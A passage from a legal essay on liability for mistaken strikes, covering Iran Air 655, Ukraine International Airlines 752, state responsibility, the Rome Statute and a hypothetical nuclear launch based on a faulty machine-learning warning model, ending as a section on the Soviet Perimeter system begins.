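| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian code only | Military code linked to F-14s |

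The plane did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read a number on a console. Rogers was directing the gun battle and relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the readout in front of him. Another officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings, probably because the pilot was busy with the climb and was not monitoring the distress frequency. Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft was twenty nautical miles away, but he waited until it was ten miles away, less than four minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

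Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that men who were already convinced they faced an F-14 unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the falling range as if it were altitude. Samuel Cox, who was director of the Navy's history command, offers another explanation in *The Fog of War* (2018). Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct answer about the American jet. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but his timeline records that an operator briefly selected 4474 when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the one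 the crew reported, which fits Cox's account but doesn't prove it.

Cox adds two facts that make the shooting harder to defend. The Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters against standing orders, and the Navy at first kept this out of the public version of the report. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the contact to be an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had better information.

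Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody had been negligent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal and sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive and mainly blamed Iran. The defense secretary sided with Crowe and had the letter withdrawn.

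The episode gives some support to automation, since software that showed Rogers the altitude might have saved the airliner. But the tapes make the United States' legal position harder to defend, because they show that the correct information was available aboard its own ship when it fired.

### Iran's case and the settlement

Iran first sought a condemnation from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), Iran was unhappy with the response and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, initially under two aviation treaties. The court's volume of pleadings, *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, dates the case from 17 May 1989 to 22 February 1996. The United States filed preliminary objections in 1991, and the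 two governments settled before the judges had ruled on any substantive issue.

The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* puts the total at $131.8 million, but only $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim. The other $70 million was part of a wider settlement of financial disputes between the two countries. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), which hears such disputes in The Hague, recorded that the total included money from existing bank accounts.

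The agreement records that the United States recognised the shootdown as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret", but it contains no admission of a breach. Iran gave up all claims connected with the case, and both sides agreed that the settlement would not set a legal precedent.

The United States had taken the same position from the start. *Denial of Liability* (2017), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, covers its original offer of compensation *ex gratia*, as a humanitarian gesture and not a legal debt. Some scholars infer from such payments that states do not regard reasonable mistakes as violations. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds this unconvincing, because states also pay *ex gratia* for obvious violations. The *ex gratia* offer is therefore weak evidence of whether the shooting was lawful.

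### Attribution and breach

Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state can escape responsibility for conduct that would otherwise be a breach if it shows one of a few listed circumstances, including self-defence and force majeure.

Attribution was never in doubt in 1988, because a warship's captain is an organ of the state, and Rogers's breach of standing orders did not change that. Using a machine does not change attribution either, because the law attributes the conduct of people and institutions, and software is equipment they use. In the test scenario, the launch would still be the state's act even if engineers traced the error to a supplier's faulty code. Whether an officer committed a crime and whether a manufacturer owes the victims' families anything are separate questions.

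Attribution is harder when a weapon fires by itself. Pacholska reports that some scholars would not attribute the conduct of a fully autonomous machine to a state that lacked direct and effective control over it. She replies that a commander still has to authorise the weapon's deployment, and that this decision makes the state responsible for the effects. If anyone ever fielded a weapon that could change its own rules of operation, she would treat it much like a state organ. In the test scenario a person gives the order, so these questions do not arise.

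A mistaken strike breaches the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter unless self-defence justifies it. It may also breach humanitarian law, where the kind of mistake matters. Rogers misidentified his target. Lawyers disagree on whether an honest error of that sort violates the principle of distinction, which on its wording seems to depend only on what the attacker hit. According to Pacholska, the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission held in 2005 that the principle has a subjective element. The president in the test scenario is wrong about whether an attack has taken place, but may know exactly what the missiles will hit. An honest mistake about the warning would not excuse a strike that the president knew would kill an excessive number of civilians.

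### Why force majeure rarely covers a malfunction

Force majeure would not excuse a launch based on a false warning, even if the government argued that the software's failure was beyond its control. The defense covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, outside the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. One of the commission's examples is bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into foreign territory. A false warning gives the president a bad reason to launch, but the president can still comply with the law by declining.

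Force majeure fits better if a system fires without an order, perhaps because another state has secretly tampered with it. Even so, a state cannot rely on this plea if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it had assumed the risk. The commission's commentary allows the plea if the state contributed unwittingly and in good faith. But a government that uses a machine-learning model for nuclear warning knows that such models can fail on unfamiliar inputs and that adversaries will try to deceive them, so it would struggle to call either event unforeseen. If sabotage caused the launch, the saboteur could be responsible for its interference, and the state that fired could still be responsible for the launch.

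The plea would fail if the strike amounted to aggression. Under another of the articles, neither force majeure nor the other listed circumstances can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which states may never depart. The commission counts the prohibition of aggression among these norms.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

That leaves self-defence. The dispute is over whether a reasonable belief in an attack is enough to satisfy Article 51.

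CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, sets out the strict view in *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a page that deals mainly with cyber operations. Attribution and breach are objective, so what officials believed does not matter, and the commission's list of excuses does not include mistake. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country does so at its own risk. CCDCOE acknowledges a few contrary opinions, including one in a report by James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the articles, but notes that their proponents seldom develop them. On self-defence, it cites the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Oil Platforms*.

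*Oil Platforms* arose from the same conflict as Flight 655. American forces attacked Iranian platforms in October 1987, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker, and again in April 1988, after a mine damaged an American frigate. In November 2003, the newspaper Dawn reported, the Court found the attacks unjustified but rejected Iran's claim for compensation. The judges required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack against it, and they found the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive" but insufficient. They also held that the "strict and objective" test of necessity leaves a government no "measure of discretion".

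The strict reading relies on that last passage, which does not settle the matter. The United States had argued that Iran did attack it, so the Court had no honest mistake to consider. The remark about discretion answered a claim that a treaty with Iran should leave a government some latitude in judging its security needs. The ruling on proof is the greater obstacle for a state that acted on a false warning, because it could never prove an attack that did not happen.

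In January 2020, a week after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic began a series on mistakes of fact for EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He found some support for a more lenient rule in the reactions to Flight 655. The United States had suggested that it might not be responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. Milanovic tentatively concluded that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction, if the need was as urgent as Webster's formula requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, likewise judges a state's decision by what it could know at the time.

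A handful of diplomatic statements about one incident is thin evidence of a rule, and some of them came from American allies. There are also arguments of principle for leniency, since governments can rarely be certain that an attack is under way, and a strict rule would put a state that took every care in the same legal position as an aggressor. But the people killed had done nothing wrong, and the state that chose the sensors and set the rules for firing was far better placed to prevent the mistake. A lenient rule might also give an excuse to a government looking for a war.

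Vidmar, in a paper for the Jean Monnet Program, criticises the commission's articles for failing to separate justifications, which make an act lawful, from excuses, which apply to acts that remain wrongful. Vidmar classes self-defence as a justification. If a reasonable mistake could justify a nuclear strike, the strike would be lawful, and the country it hit could arguably not claim self-defence when it fired back. That result is hard to accept, and treating the mistake as an excuse would avoid it, because the strike would still be unlawful and the victim would keep its right to respond. This argument is an inference from Vidmar's distinction, which the paper does not apply to false warnings.

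*Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, proposes a compromise in which a reasonable mistake would reduce what a state has to pay but leave it responsible. The commission's articles allow for another compromise, because they leave open whether a state with a valid excuse must still compensate for material loss.

### Both readings applied to the test scenario

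On the strict reading, the state in the test scenario clearly broke Article 2(4) when it launched, because no attack had occurred, no matter how good its software was or how sincerely its president believed the state was under attack.

The lenient reading requires the mistake to be honest, which nobody would dispute here, and the emergency to leave no time for anything else. A captain who has only one ship and believes a fighter is ten miles away comes much closer to meeting Webster's formula than a government that could retaliate with its submarines the next day.

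The mistake must also be reasonable, and whether it is depends on whose belief counts. Fogarty judged Rogers by what his officers had told him. But the state owes the obligation, and the United States had more information than Rogers did. Consoles on his ship showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and another American captain had concluded that it was an airliner. Given all that information, the mistake looks much less reasonable. In the test scenario, the president may have no reason to doubt the warning, even though an engineer knows that nobody tested the model on certain cloud conditions or a radar operator sees nothing on the screen.

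It seems better to count everything the state's organs knew, because otherwise a government could protect itself by keeping its leader uninformed. No court has decided the point. Hathaway and Khan (2024) offer some support in *“Mistakes” in War*, arguing that the law holds states, as well as individuals, responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

### What care a state would have to show

No treaty or judgment specifies how carefully a state must test a warning model before relying on it in self-defence. If reasonableness is the standard, a court would have to look at decisions made years before the alarm.

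Developers would at least need to try the model on things that have fooled warning systems before, such as sunlight on clouds, falling rocket bodies and stray test data, and have a separate team attempt to deceive it. They would also need evidence of how often it gives false alarms, which is hard to obtain when false alarms have to be very rare. Suppose a government wants to be 95% confident that a model gives fewer than one false alarm every ten years. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in a period *T* is

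P(no false alarms) = e^(−*rT*).

This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. If *r* is one in ten years, the model would have to run for about thirty years without a false alarm, and that period would start again after any substantial retraining. Engineers could shorten it by using recorded data and simulations, but the result would then be only as reliable as the simulations.

Once the model was in service, the state would have to keep comparing the model's reports with what happened, particularly after a software update or the launch of a new satellite. It would also need a rule for taking the model out of use after an unexplained alarm. A court might excuse a state for running a faulty system again to diagnose the error, as NORAD did in June 1980, but probably not if its output could be presented to a president as a confirmed attack.

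The recommendations made after the Vincennes attack offer practical guidance on cross-checking. The US Department of Defense investigation recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the transponder equipment follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the picture just before the captain fired. The equivalent in a warning centre would be an officer assigned to compare the model's conclusion with the separate sensor reports and authorised to object. This may not be enough, because the captain of the Sides reached the right answer with inferior equipment but stayed silent, deferring to a ship with a better radar. Staff at a single radar site could defer to a fusion model for the same reason unless they were trained to report disagreement.

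A state might do all this and still be unable to prove it. The evidence would include the limits of its sensors, the model's training data and the alarm threshold, and an enemy could use these details to blind or deceive the system. The International Court of Justice can ask for secret documents but cannot seize them. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. Withholding documents would do more harm to a state pleading reasonable mistake, because those documents would be its own proof of care.

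A government's unsupported account would not be a good substitute. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The plane was actually climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

Investigators could correct the record because Aegis had stored the aircraft's position second by second, along with the buttons the operators had pressed. A machine-learning system could keep an equally complete log of its input data and confidence scores, but perhaps nobody could answer the main question, which is why the model classified glare as missiles. On the strict reading, a court would not need that answer, which is a practical argument for that reading.

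### Remedies after nuclear use

Full reparation requires the responsible state to restore what it can, pay for the rest and, where payment is not enough, acknowledge the wrong. At the average payment per death in the 1996 settlement, compensation for a million deaths would be about $249 billion, excluding injuries, destroyed cities and contaminated land. Courts have awarded much less for mass killing. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for an unlawful war, though Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

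Iraq paid about $52 billion in compensation for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, through a UN commission funded from its oil revenue, over about three decades. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council imposed the scheme. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states can veto any such measure.

The victim state would also have trouble bringing a case, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. Iran sued under treaties that both countries had signed, and the United States still contested the Court's jurisdiction. *Oil Platforms* rested on a 1955 treaty of friendship that Washington has since ended. Among nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan accept the Court's general jurisdiction, and their reservations would exclude most disputes of this kind. Britain's expressly covers nuclear weapons. A state that won its case would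 depend on the Security Council to enforce the judgment. When Nicaragua sought enforcement in 1986, after winning a case against the United States, Washington vetoed the resolution.

Iran waited more than seven years for its settlement. A country struck by mistake with nuclear weapons might have minutes or hours to decide whether to strike back, so an immediate admission of error could matter more to both sides than any later payment. Showing that the attack was unintended would weaken the legal case for retaliation. But the admission would also be evidence against the state that made it, so a government worried about liability might hesitate to make it.

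## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and the criminal liability of individuals

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran admitted three days later that its forces had mistaken the plane for a hostile target, and an Iranian military court eventually sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison. Nobody stood trial for shooting down Flight 655, so the Ukrainian case is better evidence of how criminal law treats individuals after a mistaken attack. The Tor-M1 launcher, a Soviet design, did not use machine learning, but its operator acted on false information from his own equipment, as the officers do in the test scenario.

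### How the unit came to fire

Iran had just launched missiles at American forces in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. It expected a counter-attack but kept its airspace open. World of Aviation reported that Iran raised its air-defence alert at about 4 a.m., which made the military responsible for approving civilian departures, and that the military approved Flight 752 at 6.10. The plane took off about two minutes later. One part of Iran's air defences therefore cleared a flight that another part attacked within minutes.

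Iran traced the error to the launcher's recent move to a new position. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the first official findings blamed the crew for failing to realign the system, which made its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, put the error at 105 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport, southeast of the launcher, but would have appeared to the operator to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

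The operator was supposed to contact a coordination centre to verify the target and get permission to fire. According to Iran, communication with his superiors failed and he fired without permission.

Canada's government set up its own inquiry. Its Forensic Team's report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, accepts that a misalignment was likely but doubts that it was impossible to notice. The unit had probably been operational for six hours. If it followed Iran's stated rules, it had very likely been in touch with its command post about earlier departures from the same airport, and an error of 105 degrees should have been obvious. Iran says the misalignment happened during a 100-metre move at 4.54 a.m. and that the unit was then on standby until 6.07. The Forensic Team called this unsubstantiated, although its missile experts agreed that switching off the radars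 would have made the error harder to detect.

The Canadian inquiry found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down a civilian aircraft, so Iran's account may well be broadly right. But Iran was investigating itself, and it placed most of the blame on one launcher crew.

### The Iranian trial

According to Mehr News' *آخرین وضعیت پرونده رسیدگی به سانحه پرواز PS۷۵۲ اوکراین*, which relays the Iranian judiciary's version, the ten defendants held different military ranks and the first hearings took place in November 2021. The court objected to a decision not to prosecute part of the case and sent that part back to the prosecutors. It gave its verdict in April 2023. The court sentenced the launcher's commander to thirteen years, according to JURIST's *Ukraine dispatch* (2023), and the indictment accused him of firing without authorisation and against the command post's order.

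Iran has since given a slightly different account, stating in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025) at the International Court of Justice that its forces fired "without obtaining authorisation". Failing to get permission is a lesser fault than defying an order to hold fire, and a unit that had lost contact with its command post might never have received such an order. The difference matters for the guilt of both the operator and his superiors, but the published evidence does not show which account is correct.

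The case was still open in Iran six years after the shootdown. A lawyer for some of the families told the Iranian news agency ILNA, in *جزئیات جدید از پرونده جانباختگان پرواز PS752*, that the sentences ranged from ten years for the first defendant to one year. An appeal court had revised them after Iran's Supreme Court objected that regular army personnel had received harsher punishments than Revolutionary Guard personnel. The appeal court also told prosecutors to examine the role of senior commanders, but those commanders had since died and the prosecutors closed that part of the file. The rest of the case was back before the Supreme Court.

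The lawyer said most families had withdrawn their complaints because they rejected the proceedings. His own clients had wanted other people prosecuted, and they still wanted to know who gave the order to fire and why. The victims' states called the trial a "sham", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK*.

Even a flawed trial can show which charges a prosecutor can easily formulate. An operator who fires without permission breaks a rule, whatever he believed about his target. Nobody in the test scenario breaks a rule of that kind. The officers report their system's output, the president has the authority to launch, and the crews check that the order is genuine.

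### The international cases

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain have brought two cases against Iran. The first rests on the Montreal Convention of 1971, which requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aviation. Acting together as the International Coordination and Response Group (2022), the four countries requested arbitration in December 2022 and alleged that members of the Revolutionary Guard had launched the missiles "unlawfully and intentionally". They sued at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, and also accused Iran of failing to take all practicable measures to prevent the attack and failing to prosecute it impartially (International Coordination and Response Group, 2023).

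The convention uses the words "unlawfully and intentionally" to define a crime that individuals commit, so a mistaken belief may matter here even though the defendant is a state. The operator plainly meant to fire, but if he took the airliner for a warplane or a missile, it is less clear that he intended to destroy a civil aircraft. The convention does not cover military aircraft. The Court has not reached this question because Iran's objections to its jurisdiction suspended the proceedings on the merits. The four states answered those objections in May 2025.

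Their second case, brought before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in January 2024, largely avoids the problem of intent. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and does not mention the shooter's state of mind. Iran replied that the four states had never negotiated in good faith, because they insisted that it first admit a breach. It also argued that Britain had not proved any of its nationals were on board. The Council rejected these arguments in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Brazil dissented, writing that a demand for an admission of responsibility seemed incompatible with genuine negotiation.

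Iran's appeal to the International Court of Justice in April 2025 paused the Council's case. PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a chronology from the victims' families, lists the four states' reply of 27 March 2026 as the latest step. More than six years after the shootdown, neither case had produced a decision on whether Iran broke the law. Iran calls the shootdown an error but denies that it breached either treaty.

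In September 2022, the families also asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, to examine the case as part of the existing investigation into crimes in Ukraine. Iran is not a party to the Rome Statute, but VOA reports that the families argue the Court has jurisdiction over what happened on board because the plane was registered in Ukraine. The argument is untested, and one difficulty is that the missile crew fired from the ground in Iran. PS752 Justice notes that the prosecutor has not announced an investigation.

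### What the Rome Statute requires

The Statute has no offence of using nuclear weapons. India proposed one at the Rome conference in 1998 and failed to get it adopted. A prosecutor would therefore have to bring a nuclear launch within a general offence, and three are plausible:

- intentionally directing an attack against civilians;
- intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated;
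- aggression, which only people in control of a state's political or military action can commit.

Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the default mental element. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the Court's appeals judges held that this awareness requires virtual certainty. Recklessness, which is knowing that something might well happen, generally falls short of the standard. Negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, falls further short.

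Other courts have been somewhat stricter with defendants. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for the crime of attacking civilians, but it too excluded negligence.

The United States applied a similar standard after an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The military found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, and it disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, explained that the term "war crime" was generally reserved for intentional acts. The decision deserves some suspicion because the United States was judging its own troops,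 but it is consistent with the Rome Statute.

A mistake of fact that negates the mental element excludes liability under Article 32, even if the mistake is unreasonable. An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile does not intend to attack civilians, however careless he is. But it is harder to prove that an unreasonable belief was sincere. A lone alarm has about a 1% chance of being real, according to the calculation in the section on false warnings. A president who understood that figure could hardly claim to have believed an attack was under way.

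Combatants benefit from this rule because the law permits them to destroy military targets. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. The court held that it would make no difference if they had believed the plane was military, because they were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot at any aircraft. Regular missile crews would normally have the right to shoot at military aircraft.

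Article 28, on command responsibility, is the main provision in the Statute that allows liability for something close to negligence. Military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The test for civilian superiors is narrower, and they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Because the article requires a crime by a subordinate, it does not cover a commander who should have known only that a sensor was unreliable.

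Under Article 27, the Rome Statute applies equally to heads of state, and they have no immunity before the International Criminal Court. The article creates no special liability for them, so a prosecutor still has to prove the same mental element as for anyone else.

### Five people in the test scenario

The *developer* built a model that classified something harmless as five missiles. The Statute punishes people who assist a crime, but the usual form of assistance requires them to act for the purpose of facilitating it, and a careless engineer has no such purpose. An engineer who hid a known defect to meet a deadline would be more blameworthy but would probably still escape criminal liability. The result is different for a saboteur who designed the model to report a false attack and so provoke a war, because Article 25 covers people who commit a crime through another person, even an innocent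 one. The Court cannot try the supplier because it tries only human beings, but a company may face civil claims.

The *tester* approved the model without trying it on cases such as sunlight reflected from high cloud, which looks like negligence. If the tester falsified the results, many countries could prosecute for fraud or false official statements, but the offence would be lying about the software, and the deaths would matter mainly at sentencing. Article 28 does not apply, because a tester has no authority over the forces that launch.

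The warning officer made an honest mistake of fact by passing on a report that appeared genuine. If the officer had also noticed that one radar showed nothing and left this out, national military law might treat the omission as dereliction of duty, or in some countries perhaps as manslaughter. Under the Rome Statute, the omission would be recklessness at most, unless the officer knew the alarm was false. The Iranian operator was in a weaker legal position because he controlled the weapon and fired without permission.

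The *commander* who briefs the president and transmits the order could be liable in two ways. The first is command responsibility, which fails if neither the warning staff nor the missile crews committed a crime. The second is the commander's own part in the strike. Commanders usually know the targets and have estimates of the casualties. If those estimates show plainly excessive civilian deaths, a false belief about the warning may not excuse the commander, who may also have had a duty to refuse the order.

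Whether the *head of state* is liable for giving the order depends on the charge. For aggression, a prosecutor must prove that the leader was aware of the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the UN Charter. A leader who sincerely believes that missiles are on the way lacks that awareness, so the mistake is probably a complete defence.

A mistaken belief that the other country has attacked does not negate intent in a deliberate strike on civilians. A president who orders a city destroyed in order to kill its inhabitants intends to kill them whether or not the attack is real. Self-defence is also unlikely to help. Article 31 recognises it for individuals, but only if their response is reasonable and proportionate, and taking part in a defensive military operation is not enough by itself.

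The charge of excessive harm falls between these two. A president who believes that the enemy has fired five missiles and is about to fire more will anticipate a large military advantage from destroying the remaining silos. The Court would assess that advantage using the information the president had, even though it was false. The deaths may not look clearly excessive if the silos are in a remote area, but they may if the silos are near a large town, because a president who has seen the estimates knows that civilians will die. These conclusions are inferences, since no prosecutor has ever charged anyone with ordering a nuclear strike, but they suggest that the choice of target would matter more to the leader's guilt than the quality of the software.

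### A missing rule or a missing court

In one version of the scenario, the president orders a strike on remote silos, and everyone involved acts carefully and in good faith. Perhaps hundreds of people die, yet nobody has committed an international crime. This gap is in the law itself, so stricter enforcement would not close it.

In another version, the president aims at a city. This is a crime, and the evidence may be strong, but probably no court could try the president. That failure of enforcement has little to do with AI, since the same president could have acted on a false report from a spy. Flight 752 involves both kinds of problem. It is doubtful that the operator's honest mistake was a war crime, and the failure to examine senior commanders while they were alive was a failure of enforcement.

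Enforcement is weak because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have not joined the Court. The United States, Russia and Israel signed the Statute in 2000 and later announced that they would not ratify it. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed.

Britain and France are parties to the Statute, but France declared on ratification that the war crimes provisions "relate solely to conventional weapons" and can neither regulate nor prohibit the possible use of nuclear weapons. France allowed for a change only if nuclear weapons were comprehensively banned and the parties added them to the Statute by amendment. Britain was less direct and drew the Court's attention to its earlier statements on humanitarian treaties, including the one on nuclear weapons.

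France's declaration may not have its intended effect, because Article 120 forbids reservations, and a statement that removed a whole class of weapons from the Court's jurisdiction would arguably be void. New Zealand declared that limiting the war crimes article to conventional weapons would be inconsistent with humanitarian law, and Sweden recalled the International Court of Justice's finding that this law applies to nuclear weapons. New Zealand and Sweden seem to have the better argument, because the war crimes article's general offences do not distinguish between weapons. Only the International Criminal Court could settle the matter, and it has never had occasion to do so.

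Staying out of the treaty only partly protects a state's leaders. The Court can try nationals of non-parties for war crimes committed on a party's territory, and it probably has jurisdiction if the missiles land there. A Russian or American strike on Germany or Japan could therefore come before it, but a strike on China could do so only if the Security Council referred the case. The limits are tighter for aggression, because the Court cannot try nationals of non-parties for it without a referral, and neither Britain nor France has ratified the amendments on that crime.

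The Court also has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. It issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a party to the treaty, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024. In November 2024, the Court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The two warrants show that the Court is willing to seek the arrest of leaders of nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

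A country's courts generally cannot try another country's sitting head of state, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in the *Arrest Warrant* judgment of 2002. Prosecution at home is possible in principle, but it became much harder for an American president in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* that presidents have absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers. The ruling did not concern military orders, but a president would surely claim that a launch order falls within those powers.

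### Whether AI opens a new gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a new responsibility gap. He considered who would be to blame if such a weapon committed a war crime. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose the wrong targets, that the commander could not predict or control its choice, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons would be unethical.

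Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, answered critics of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) by pointing out that a human still decides how to program the system and when to use it. A programmer who designs it to commit war crimes is liable, and so is a commander who deploys it in circumstances where its use would be criminal.

Schmitt's reply is correct, but it covers only people who know what the system will do. The difficult case is a system that passes its tests and then fails in a way nobody expected. The commander who deployed it remains answerable to the military and can lose the command, but because the failure was unexpected, a prosecutor cannot prove the intent that Article 30 requires. Having a human make the launch decision does not solve this either, because someone who launches in response to a false warning may lack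 criminal intent.

A better reply to Sparrow is that the gap existed before AI. Criminal law has rarely punished honest mistakes in war, such as the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 and the airstrike on the Kunduz hospital. Many lawyers would not call this a defect. Punishing people who neither intended nor foresaw a disaster may be unjust, and it could make officers slower to report mistakes.

Machine learning could still widen the accountability gap. After Flight 655, a general could single out one officer who had passed on unchecked reports. In the test scenario, the knowledge that might have prevented the strike may be divided among an engineer who knows what is missing from the training data, a tester who knows which conditions nobody tried, and an officer who knows what one radar shows. Each has a better excuse than one person who knew all three things. However, test reports and engineers'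 warnings create a record, and a commander who received a clear warning about a fault could no longer plead ignorance of the risk. That would make recklessness easier to prove, but it would lead to a conviction only if the offence requires no more than recklessness.

States could lower the threshold for criminal liability by making it a domestic crime to recklessly put a nuclear warning system into service or to conceal its known faults. The law would apply to developers and testers as well as commanders. Prosecutors could act before anything went wrong, and they would not have to treat the launch itself as a war crime.

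### Liability without fault

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, suggests leaving criminal law largely as it is and making states pay. In *War Torts* (2016), she accepted that an autonomous weapon could do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down a passenger jet, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Her remedy, the "war tort", is named after tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries. It would make the state using the weapon liable for serious violations of humanitarian law even if no individual was to blame.

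That version fits the test scenario poorly, because a person ordered the launch and the missiles did not select their own targets. Crootof's second article under the same title, published in 2022, proposed a broader scheme in which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act was lawful. The scheme would apply regardless of the technology used, so it would cover a strike based on a false warning.

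How much Crootof's rule of liability without fault would add depends on the unresolved dispute over mistaken self-defence. If an honest mistake never excuses a state, the state in the test scenario already owes full reparation, and the rule would change little. If a reasonable mistake does excuse it, the victims may receive nothing under existing law, and the rule would make a large difference. Victims would also not have to prove how the model failed, and the state would not have to reveal secrets about its sensors to show how careful it had been.

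International law already has one rule of this kind. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up. The Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability. The precedent shows that a nuclear-armed state can accept such a rule, but the damage was small, nobody died, and the rule did not affect Soviet military plans.

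The proposal would be much harder to apply after a nuclear strike. A state that had just fought a nuclear war might be unable to pay, and victims would still need a court with jurisdiction and a means of enforcement, which they lack now. The proposal also faces a moral objection, because a payment due regardless of fault does not establish that anyone did wrong, and the families of Flight 752's victims have asked above all to know who was responsible. Crootof intends her scheme to operate alongside criminal law, which partly answers this objection, but in the silo version of the test scenario there would be no crime to prosecute.

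The rule would probably add little deterrence beyond the fear of nuclear retaliation, at least for a president with minutes to decide. It might have more influence years earlier, when a finance ministry is considering whether to pay for further tests. It could also make a government more willing to admit at once that a launch was a mistake, because the government would owe compensation whether or not it did.

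## Perimeter and the delegation of a launch decision in advance

The crews that shot down Flight 655 and Flight 752 decided to fire after they thought they had seen a threat. A government can also set the conditions for firing in advance and leave junior officers, or a machine, to apply them. The best-known example is Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear strike had killed its leaders. Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so any conclusion about AI drawn from it is an inference.

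### How Perimeter worked

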